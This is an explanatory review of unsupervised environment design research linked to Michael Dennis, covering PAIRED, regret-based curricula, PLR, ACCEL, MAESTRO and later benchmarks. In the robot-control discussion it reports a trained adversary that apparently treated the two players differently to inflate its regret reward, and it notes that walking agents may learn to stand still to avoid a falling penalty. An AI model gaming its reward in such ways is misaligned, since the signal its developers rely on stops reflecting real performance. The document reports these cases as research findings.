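# Michael Dennis's influence on open-endedness and curriculum research in AI safety

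## What environment design is and how PAIRED works

In unsupervised environment design (UED), a program rather than a person chooses the situations an AI agent trains on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the term and an algorithm called PAIRED. Michael Dennis, then a doctoral student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley, shared first authorship with Natasha Jaques of Google Research. Dennis is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team and worked on Genie 1 and 2, models that generate playable worlds, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

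UED is part of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Its return is the reward it collects over one attempt, with later rewards counting for a little less: U(π) = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, typically just below 1.

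A developer also has to build the environment in which the agent collects this reward, which is difficult. Suppose the developer wants to train a robot in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in a huge number of arrangements, some stacked on others, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical. Even a developer who knew every edge case would need a long time to write them all down with sensible frequencies. In his dissertation, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) treated this as one case of a "specification bottleneck", in which computation keeps getting cheaper while telling a machine exactly which problem to solve keeps getting harder.

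The 2020 paper lets the developer leave part of the environment unspecified. Researchers usually model an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, actions and observations, plus functions that determine how the state changes and what reward follows. Dennis and Jaques's team added a set Θ of free parameters that help determine how the state changes. In a maze, a setting θ might determine where the walls, the start and the goal go. In a robot simulation, it might be a series of pushes, one at each time step. Once θ is fixed, the result is an ordinary environment, which the field calls a level (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). UED is the problem of using the agent's current policy to choose a distribution over levels that will help the agent learn. The distribution can change as the policy improves, and the resulting sequence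 of levels is a curriculum.

### Three rules for choosing levels

We can call the agent the student and the process that chooses levels the teacher. The teacher needs a rule for ranking levels. Dennis and colleagues noticed that decision theorists had already studied the candidate rules under the name "decisions under ignorance", meaning choices where nobody can put probabilities on the states of the world.

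Domain randomization, the standard baseline, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. It corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally likely when there are no grounds for thinking one more likely than another. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a teacher whose utility is the same constant for every level. Random draws rarely produce structure. In *PAIRED*, a blog post about the work, Jaques and Dennis (2021) showed an agent that failed in Four Rooms, a very simple layout of four connected rooms, after training on many randomly scattered obstacles. The random generator could have produced Four Rooms but almost never did, so the agent had not learned to walk around walls.

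A minimax adversary goes to the other extreme and looks for the level on which the student scores worst. This approach is based on Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Dennis uses chess as an example where the rule works well, since a player prepared for the strongest possible opponent will do well against any opponent, and any simple model of a typical opponent would be wrong. The rule works badly for mazes, because the worst maze is one with the goal walled off, and a student can learn nothing from it.

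Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, replaces the raw score with a comparison. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best return any policy could get there minus the return π gets:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where π* is the optimal policy for that level. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. A teacher working on this principle looks for the level where the student falls furthest short of what is achievable, and a level nobody can solve has no shortfall at all.

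Two small payoff tables in the 2020 paper's appendix show how the rules differ. In one, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A, which gives up 100 points on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Minimax regret picks B, whose largest regret is 1. In the other table, any score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on all five levels, while five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Averaging over random levels ranks these five higher, 80 to 75, although each fails on one level. Minimax regret picks the policy that always scores 75, because its regret is never above 25.

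The paper also proves that the correspondence with decision theory extends beyond these three rules. In finite environments, any ranking of policies can be reproduced by some way of choosing levels, provided the ranking never prefers a policy whose best outcome is worse than another's worst outcome and meets a technical condition about ties. So designing a new teacher amounts to choosing a rule for making decisions under ignorance, and vice versa.

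The following example shows what each teacher does in practice and is invented except for the scoring formula. In the 2020 mazes, an agent that reached the goal at step M of at most T earned 1 − 0.9 × M/T. The example assumes T = 250, ignores discounting, and uses the return of a second, stronger agent in place of the best achievable return.

| Invented level | Student's return | Stronger agent's return | Regret |
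|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room, both arrive in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around; stronger agent takes 50 steps, student manages the same in one try out of ten | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Domain randomization gives each level a third of the training time. The minimax adversary picks the level with the walled-off goal, because 0 is lower than 0.08. The regret-maximizing teacher picks the level with one wall to walk around, the only one of the three where the student can improve with practice.

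### The training loop

Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy for every level, and having that policy would make training an agent unnecessary. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) replaces the optimal policy with a second learner. Three neural networks train together: the protagonist, which is the student the developer cares about; the antagonist, which plays the same levels; and the adversary, which builds the levels. All three start with random weights.

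Each round begins with the adversary building a level. In the maze experiments, the level was a grid of 15 × 15 tiles with a fixed border, which left 169 tiles to fill. The adversary's first action placed the agent, its second placed the goal, and its next fifty placed walls. Placing a wall on an occupied tile had no effect, so a level could have fewer than fifty walls.

The protagonist and the antagonist then each play the level several times, seeing only a 5 × 5 patch at any moment. The regret estimate is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average return.

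Finally, all three networks update by ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and the next round begins. The experiments did not always follow this algorithm. In the runs that measured how complex the learned behaviour became, the two players learned better from the plain maze reward, so only the adversary trained on regret. The researchers guessed that regret was too noisy a signal for a player, since half of it depends on an opponent the player cannot see.

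The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable level, because both players score zero and the difference between their scores is zero. It also gets none for a level both players have mastered. It gets a reward only when the antagonist solves a level that the protagonist does not, and the antagonist's success shows that the level can be solved.

That leaves a great many levels, some barely beyond the protagonist and some far beyond it. A reward for speed determines which of them produces the most regret. Jaques and Dennis explain this with an extreme case in which the antagonist is perfect and the protagonist scores zero on everything. Regret then equals the antagonist's return, which is highest where the route is shortest. In the invented example, a long maze that takes the antagonist 200 steps would give a regret of only 0.28, even if the protagonist failed it every time, compared with 0.74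 for the single wall. So the adversary does best with the easiest level the protagonist still fails. When the protagonist learns that level, the regret disappears and the adversary has to find something a little harder, so the levels get harder without anyone programming their order.

The same arithmetic can stall the adversary at the start of training. If its random early mazes are almost all impossible, regret is almost always zero and the adversary has almost no signal to learn from. The researchers suspected this had happened when they tried a different design, in which the adversary swept across the grid and chose what to put in each tile. The longest routes the agents learned to solve with that design averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 with the version the researchers kept.

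### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's main results are a theorem about minimax regret as a goal and a theorem about PAIRED as a way of reaching it.

The theorem about the goal concerns tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose every possible reward falls into either a success band or a failure band, and the gap between the bands is wider than either band. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then a minimax regret policy succeeds on all those levels too. This is because the policy that succeeds wherever possible always earns a reward in the same band as the best achievable reward, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

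The maze task does not meet the condition on the bands. A success earns anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, while a failure earns 0, so the success band is about nine times as wide as the gap between success and failure. The speed bonus that produces the curriculum therefore breaks the guarantee, at least at the size used here. A minimax regret policy could in principle give up on the long maze, with a regret of 0.28, if that kept it from wasting time in an easy room where being slow would produce more regret.

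The theorem about PAIRED relies on a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the three networks reach one, and the adversary and antagonist are also jointly playing their best response to the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player whose gains are the protagonist's losses, so the classical minimax theorem for zero-sum games applies.

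The joint condition rules out cases where the adversary and antagonist could do better only by changing together. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can open doors. The adversary gains nothing by building a level with a door, since both would fail it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors, since no level has one. If the adversary and antagonist changed at the same time, they would expose a gap in the protagonist's abilities. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. They also tried two variants in which the antagonist's role passed between agents, so that the antagonist could not coordinate with the adversary. Both did worse than standard PAIRED.

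As stated in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the theorems together imply that a student at equilibrium can solve every solvable level, if the reward meets the conditions. But they do not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Several networks learning against one another can cycle indefinitely, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that such learning may not converge. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proves convergence to an approximate solution, but for a different algorithm, over a finite set of levels and with added assumptions about the networks. For PAIRED, the theorems describe where training would end up if it converged, and experiments are needed to find out whether it gets close to that point.

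### The 2020 experiments

The maze experiments compared PAIRED with domain randomization, a minimax adversary (the same set-up without the antagonist), and a stand-in for POET, the closest earlier system. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019) had paired generated obstacle courses with two-legged walkers that learned to cross them, aiming for an endless supply of new challenges and solutions. POET keeps a population of courses and agents and discards courses using reward thresholds set by hand, whereas PAIRED measures difficulty by the gap between two players' rewards. Much of POET was specific to the walker, so the 2020 team ran populations of minimax adversaries and agents instead, which makes the comparison with POET a loose one.

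During training, only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer and longer passable routes, and only its agents learned to solve them. The harder test was zero-shot transfer, meaning performance on levels never seen in training, with no further learning. The researchers trained each method five times with different random seeds and gave each trained agent ten trials on every test maze. All the methods could handle an empty grid and one with fifty scattered blocks, though minimax did less well on the second. Their results differed more on the hand-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and domain randomization agents in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and minimax agents in none.

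These are real differences, but they rest on five training runs per method, and 18% is nine successes in fifty trials, which could have come from one or two good runs. The team also chose its settings using validation levels that included a different maze and a different labyrinth, so the agents had not seen the test levels, but the settings had been tuned partly on similar ones. In later tests, domain randomization was more competitive than it looks here. Dennis himself, with Vinitsky, Rocktaschel and other co-authors, wrote in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) that PAIRED has strong theory behind it but suffers from problems that hinder its performance in practice.

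The paper's other experiment used the hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At every time step, the adversary applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints. The limit on these forces rose over 300 training iterations from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. Once the limit reached its maximum, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible, and robots trained with PAIRED coped better when the researchers changed the physical conditions at test time.

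In the hopper experiment both players received identical forces, and the adversary could see only the time step. That restriction may have mattered a great deal. Dharna and colleagues describe another attempt by the PAIRED team at a robot control task, in which the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during an episode, and training failed. The adversary appeared to tell the two players apart, making the task easy for the antagonist and applying stronger forces to the protagonist. The team never established how the adversary did this. One possibility is that the players had drifted into different postures and places, so the adversary could tell from the robot's state which player was in control. The gap between the two scores measures regret only if both players face the same level, and an adversary that can recognise the antagonist has an incentive to give the players different levels.

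## How other researchers built on PAIRED

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train. In the maze experiments, it makes more than fifty decisions before it gets a single reward, and that reward depends on two other agents that are still learning. Most later methods still looked for environments with high regret, but changed how they found them.

### Replaying levels instead of building them

Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel published Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) in 2021, without Dennis. It became the popular alternative to PAIRED, though it did not build on it. Before each attempt, PLR either draws a new level at random or replays one from a buffer of the levels that look most worth practising, with a fixed probability of each. The original version ranked levels by how badly the student had predicted its own return on them. This worked well in practice, but its justification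 was heuristic.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, with Jiang and Dennis as joint first authors, introduced a theoretical framework that gives the student two teachers, a generator that makes levels and a curator that decides which old ones to replay. PLR combines a random generator with a curator, while PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator. This framework makes PLR a form of UED, so the team could apply the equilibrium argument from the PAIRED paper to it.

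The argument exposed a flaw in PLR. The student trained on fresh random levels as well as replayed ones, so at equilibrium it might give up some robustness to do well on the random ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the curator selects by regret and supplies a fraction p of the training levels, the student's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest returns available. For returns between 0 and 1, this margin is 0.2 when p = 0.9 but 1 when p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1.

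The margin disappears when p = 1. Robust PLR, the corrected version, therefore still has the student play new random levels to score them, but updates its network only on replayed ones. This restores the guarantee that a student at equilibrium has a minimax regret policy, even though the student trains on less data. As with PAIRED, training has not been shown to reach the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the curator has access to the true regret, which no practical curator does.

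### Two stand-ins for regret

PLR has no antagonist to compare the student with, so it has to estimate regret from the student's own experience. Jiang and colleagues used two estimates, both based on the student's value function V(s), a learned prediction of the return the student will collect from state s onwards.

Positive value loss measures how far an attempt beat that prediction:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜᵀ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

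T is the length of the attempt, and δₖ is the temporal-difference error, or how much better step k turned out than V had predicted. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes later errors count for less. Taking the maximum with zero discards the moments when things went worse than expected. A high score therefore means the student has just found something better than its usual behaviour. The estimate is biased because it depends on a policy that may be poor.

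Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the student's best past attempt in place of the antagonist:

(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

R_max is the highest return the student has achieved on that level, so one lucky success keeps the score high until the student can repeat it.

In the invented maze with one wall, the student got round the wall in one try out of ten, so R_max is 0.82 and an accurate V starts at 0.08. The difference is 0.74, which is exactly the regret measured with the stronger agent. But the estimate would fail if the student had never got round the wall and had learned to expect no reward. R_max, V and positive value loss would then all be 0, and the level would score the same as the one with the goal walled off. Comparing the student with an antagonist that could solve the maze would still have distinguished the two levels.

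The replay methods clearly beat PAIRED. In the maze experiments, with ten runs per method, both versions of PLR needed well under 250 million training steps to surpass the result PAIRED reached after 3 billion. Robust PLR also did better than the original PLR on unseen mazes. The team then trained agents on a car-racing task, in which the teacher defines each track with up to 12 control points, and tested them on 20 copies of Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR again beat PLR, with half as many network updates. A hybrid called REPAIRED, which added replay to PAIRED's trained adversary, improved on PAIRED but did worse than domain randomization.

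Jiang and colleagues suggested that random search beat a trained teacher because regret in these tasks may depend on only a few features of a level, so random draws find good levels often enough. They expected random search to stop working in larger and more complex design spaces.

### Editing levels

PLR can only keep levels that the random generator happens to produce, and it cannot develop a promising one further. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, with Dennis as third author, added a step that does this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) and called the resulting method ACCEL. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The student then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. ACCEL assumes that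 similar levels have similar regret, so small changes to a useful level are likely to produce another useful one.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms. Its agents came close to solving every test maze, while PLR's solved less than 80% (both results are averages of the middle half of the scores). The researchers then tried the same agents on 51 × 51 mazes, far larger than any in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% and PLR's solved 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to one wall until they reached the goal, which works in a connected maze of any size.

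The gap was larger for a two-legged walker on rough terrain, where eight parameters define a level. ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times PLR's score. Starting from simple terrain mattered more here than in the mazes. Many random terrains are too hard for a beginner to learn from, and agents that face them may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

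This was the task for which Wang, Lehman and Clune's team had built POET, and ACCEL took the idea of mutating levels and keeping the good ones from that kind of evolutionary work. It judges levels by estimated regret instead of POET's hand-set reward limits, and it trains one agent instead of a population. It produced terrain that met all three of POET's thresholds for extreme difficulty, using under 0.5% of POET's training steps. But ACCEL's agent solved only 12% of a new set of extreme levels, against 1% for PLR. Its success rates were also low on six levels modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved. Parker-Holder and colleagues accept that POET's specialists may solve terrain that a single general agent cannot.

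### Repairing the trained adversary

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), with Dennis again a co-author, examined why PAIRED's adversary did so badly. A trained generator was still appealing because it might combine what it has learned from many levels, whereas ACCEL works on one level at a time.

They found two faults. In the mazes, the adversary settled too early on a narrow set of designs, and its mazes became emptier as training went on. In the racing task, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm and data. A large gap between the two, called regret, is supposed to mark a level the protagonist can learn from, but here the protagonist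 never caught up. Because the gap stayed large, the adversary had no incentive to build anything harder.

Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, to all three networks to address the narrow designs. To address the stuck protagonist, they added behavioural cloning, which trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. The table gives average success on twelve unseen mazes after training on mazes with at most 25 wall blocks, with five runs per method.

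| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with cloning only | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus only | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 |

The repaired PAIRED performs about as well as robust PLR here, and in the racing task, a version in which each player imitated the other beat robust PLR. The best version varied by task, and in mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. The entropy bonus and imitation both change what the networks optimise, so the 2020 equilibrium theorem no longer describes the game exactly.

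Mediratta and colleagues also tested PAIRED's regret estimate. They kept the two players but replaced the trained adversary with ACCEL's random editor, and used the gap between the players' scores to decide which levels to keep. This did worse than ACCEL on the mazes. They concluded that ACCEL's positive value loss had picked better training levels than the two-player estimate, even though the two-player estimate looks more like the definition of regret.

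### Choosing the opponent along with the level

All these methods train an agent that acts alone. In a competitive game, a level's difficulty also depends on the opponent. An open room is dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against one that defends. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023), with Dennis as third author, extended UED to two-player games.

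They used a small table of the student's regret against each opponent on each level to show why a teacher should choose the level and the opponent together.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

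A teacher that ignores opponents picks level 3, which has the highest average in the bottom row. A teacher that ignores levels picks opponent C, which has the highest average in the last column. Together these choices give a regret of 0.4. The largest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A on level 1. Choosing the level and opponent separately misses this pair because A is easy on level 2 and level 1 is easy against the other two opponents.

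MAESTRO searches for pairs of levels and opponents, using frozen copies of the student from earlier in training as the opponents. For each copy, it keeps a separate buffer of levels on which the student showed high regret against that copy. A single shared buffer would not work with ordinary self-play, in which the student plays its current self, because old regret scores become inaccurate as the opponent changes.

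MAESTRO chooses a pair by finding the highest regret across all the buffers and favouring the opponent whose buffer contains it. Every other opponent has a λ/N chance of selection, where N is the number of opponents and λ is a separate setting from the one in positive value loss. The experiments set λ to 0.1, so with ten opponents the favoured one would get 91% of the games and each of the others 1%. MAESTRO then either replays a level from the chosen opponent's buffer or draws a new random one, with equal odds. As in robust PLR, the student learns only from the replayed levels.

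Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on two games. In LaserTag, two agents on a grid try to tag each other while seeing only a 5 × 5 patch. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Training grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, with walls on up to half the tiles. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race from pixel images around a track of n tiles, earning 1000/n for reaching a tile first and 500/n for reaching it second. The six comparison methods each used either random levels or robust PLR, and chose opponents in one of three ways: the current version of the agent, past versions at random, or past versions weighted by how often they win.

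The researchers trained ten agents per method for LaserTag and five for racing, then had agents from different methods compete on unseen, human-designed levels. Each pair of methods was compared over 6,500 games across 13 LaserTag levels and 2,625 races on 21 Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments, although self-play led early in LaserTag. On average, it also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates directly on the four LaserTag levels and three circuits used for that comparison. Results got worse when the researchers kept the separate buffers but chose opponents at random or by win rate, so choosing opponents and levels jointly accounts for part of the gain.

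The changes in MAESTRO's levels during training fit the argument for choosing levels and opponents together. LaserTag grids grew at first, while navigation was the hard part. Once stronger opponents joined the population, MAESTRO moved to smaller grids with many walls, where the two agents meet sooner and more often.

The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, the student plays its best response to opponents who know the level in advance. If both players can see everything, they reach a Nash equilibrium on every level the teacher uses. The theorem does not cover the MultiCarRacing results, because the second car to reach a tile still earns something and the game is therefore not strictly zero-sum. Samvelyan and colleagues left cooperative games, mixed-motive games and games with more than two players to future work.

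### When regret cannot fall

The strongest criticism of the minimax regret objective from within the programme is that the student may be unable to eliminate its regret, however long it trains. Regret compares the student with a policy that is ideal for one particular level, and the student may be unable to match that policy if it cannot tell which level it is on.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explained the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and the right end in the other, and the student can't tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. A student that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. It does best by turning at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in both.

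Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so a perfect regret-maximizing teacher always chooses T-mazes. The student has nothing more to learn from T-mazes and may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Its policy is still a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can do better. Under minimax regret, this student is as good as one that guesses equally well in T-mazes and also solves every ordinary maze.

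Dennis wrote the refinement with Beukman and five others, so it was partly a correction to his own objective. The first round finds a minimax regret policy in the usual way. Each later round fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the teacher has used so far, removes those levels, and minimizes the largest regret on the rest. The rounds continue until no levels remain. Beukman and colleagues proved that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and that the largest regret on the remaining levels never rises.

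Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a series of robust PLR buffers. In one test, the student had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the teacher decided whether to show it the answer. Rewards were ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Its students guessed correctly about one time in 64, the best possible rate, but they also failed when they could see the answer. ReMiDi's students guessed equally well and were always right when they could see the answer.

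The researchers designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they gave the teacher exact regret scores. They acknowledge that stalled learning had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate for a teacher to keep choosing levels with irreducible regret. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations could occur on which levels, and this may be unavailable in a realistic environment. The criticism matters most if UED researchers achieve what they hope for, which is better regret estimates and richer worlds where the agent often lacks information.

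### The people and the question of credit

The programme grew mainly out of a collaboration between Dennis at Berkeley and a group in London and Oxford. Rocktäschel and Grefenstette worked at both University College London (UCL) and Meta's AI laboratory, where Jiang was a doctoral student. Meta funded the papers on robust PLR, ACCEL, stabilized PAIRED and MAESTRO. In the acknowledgements of his Oxford thesis, *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder (2022) wrote that his time at Meta centred on his work with Jiang. The thesis covers robust PLR and ACCEL in a single chapter, and one of its examiners was Kenneth Stanley, a co-inventor of POET. MAESTRO became a chapter of Samvelyan's UCL thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which Rocktäschel supervised. By 2024 a newer group at Oxford around Jakob Foerster was leading the work on refined minimax regret.

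Parker-Holder was about to start at Google DeepMind when he finished his thesis in 2022, and he thanked Rocktäschel for the opportunity. Dennis now works there too.

Dennis's clearest contribution is the framework these papers share. They all use the 2020 definition of an environment with free parameters, make regret the teacher's objective, and aim to preserve or improve the guarantee of minimax regret at equilibrium. The theory also led to at least one practical change that few people would have tried otherwise, stopping PLR's student from learning on fresh levels. Dennis and Jiang shared first authorship of the paper that introduced this change, so the credit is not Dennis's alone.

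Many of the techniques in this work came from elsewhere. PLR worked before anyone connected it to regret, and ACCEL's mutation and selection came from evolutionary computing. MAESTRO's use of past opponents follows earlier work on self-play, including DeepMind's StarCraft agent AlphaStar. The phrase "environment design" has been used in symbolic AI since at least 2008. Other groups also extended PAIRED without Dennis. Mediratta and colleagues cite methods by Izzeddin Gur's team at Google, which included Jaques, and by Yuqing Du, Pieter Abbeel and Aditya Grover.

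It is harder to credit the regret objective with the performance gains than with the theory. Robust PLR and ACCEL select levels using rough estimates of regret, and in the one direct comparison on mazes, an estimate based on the student's own prediction errors did better than PAIRED's, which uses the gap between two players' scores. Dennis and his co-authors defined precisely what a teacher should look for, but the methods that did best in these experiments found useful levels with only a rough measure of it.

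## Whether the gains hold up in stronger tests and larger environments

### A stronger baseline

Until 2024, careful comparisons of these methods took a lot of computing time because the code was slow. One PAIRED run took about 213 hours with the code that Jiang, Dennis and their co-authors released alongside robust PLR. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) cut this to 1.7 hours with a library that runs both the environment and the training algorithm on a graphics processor. The three Oxford researchers worked without Dennis. The two times come from different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but ten PAIRED runs now take less than a day of machine time instead of about three months.

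Coward and colleagues used this speed to rerun the standard maze comparison. The table gives the average share of held-out mazes that each method solved. The JaxUED columns cover ten training runs per method, on training mazes with up to 60 or up to 25 walls.

| Method | Older code | JaxUED, 60 walls | JaxUED, 25 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
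| PLR | not reported | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| ACCEL | 0.75 | 0.72 | not reported |

In the older results, domain randomization scored well below robust PLR and ACCEL. With JaxUED, it scored 0.03 above robust PLR and 0.03 below ACCEL, but ten runs are too few to separate scores this close. ACCEL and PAIRED also used more environment steps than domain randomization in the 60-wall comparison. With 25 walls, domain randomization had the highest score.

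Part of the change may come from a flaw in the older baseline. The older code ran domain randomization inside the PLR training loop. That loop runs a batch of levels for a fixed number of steps and then moves on, losing the data from unfinished attempts. JaxUED lets each attempt finish before it draws a new level.

These results weaken the claim that choosing levels by estimated regret clearly beats using random levels in small mazes, and the evidence that robust PLR improves on the original PLR. They do not affect the equilibrium theorems or PAIRED's advantage over a minimax adversary. Coward and colleagues did not rerun the walking task, where ACCEL's lead was much larger than in the mazes.

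### Whether the estimates find regret

If random levels do about as well as selected ones, regret may be the wrong criterion, or the methods may be failing to find high-regret levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence for the second explanation. The researchers built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. They took the best agent that PLR had trained there and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of the agent's success rate. They then checked which of these levels the usual regret estimates ranked highest.

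Neither estimate reliably picked out levels the agent solved only some of the time. MaxMC slightly favoured levels the agent already solved. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had mastered. Both estimates rely on the agent's predictions of its own return, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect are poor when the agent sees so little of its surroundings.

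They proposed scoring levels by learnability instead, using a formula from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). The first factor is the chance that the agent succeeds and has something to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve.

If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is p(1 − p), which is regret multiplied by the success rate. At p = 0.1, regret is 0.9 and learnability is 0.09. At p = 0.5, regret falls to 0.5 but learnability reaches its maximum of 0.25. At p = 1, both are 0. Regret is therefore highest on the hardest solvable levels, while learnability is highest on those the agent solves half the time. Learnability is also easier to measure, because an impossible level scores 0 without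 anyone having to identify it as impossible.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) chooses levels without an antagonist or a value function. With its default settings, it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 training updates, half of each batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. SFL then discards the collection and repeats the process. The extra play adds computation, but it takes little time in a fast simulator.

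Rutherford and colleagues also changed the test, because success on a few hand-designed mazes is weak evidence of worst-case performance, which minimax regret is supposed to improve. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and selected the levels where that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again on those levels so that bad luck in the first ten attempts would not distort the result.

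In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on its worst levels than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL. In the standard mazes, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed test set, and SFL was again clearly ahead on the worst levels. However, the test can only reveal weaknesses on levels that the random generator produces, and it almost never produces a layout like Four Rooms.

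Near-exact regret also did well when every level was solvable. In single-robot JaxNav, the researchers gave one version of the algorithm only solvable levels and ranked them by 1 − p, which closely matches true regret in that task. This version was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When the researchers included impossible levels, the same score did badly because it ranked those levels highest. The fault therefore lay in the estimates of regret, and the test did not count against the theory.

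Learnability applies to fewer settings than regret, because it assumes deterministic environments and tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If a coin flip decides the outcome of a level, the agent's success rate p stays at 0.5 and the level keeps the highest possible score, although the agent has nothing to learn from it.

### How far small worlds can carry the argument

Researchers have mostly tested the methods in very small environments, such as mazes of 169 tiles and walking terrain with eight parameters. They often judge the agents on a small set of hand-made levels, many of which later papers reuse. Jiang and colleagues expected random search to stop finding useful levels in larger spaces, and a better scoring rule would then have no useful levels to select. A method could lead on every maze benchmark and still not help a developer train a warehouse robot.

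*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* shows that this becomes a problem as soon as a key and a locked door are added to the standard maze. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so only a small share of levels train it to fetch the key. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the usual regret estimates, and SFL did poorly too. Learnability depends only on whether attempts succeed, which may be too little information when useful levels are this rare.

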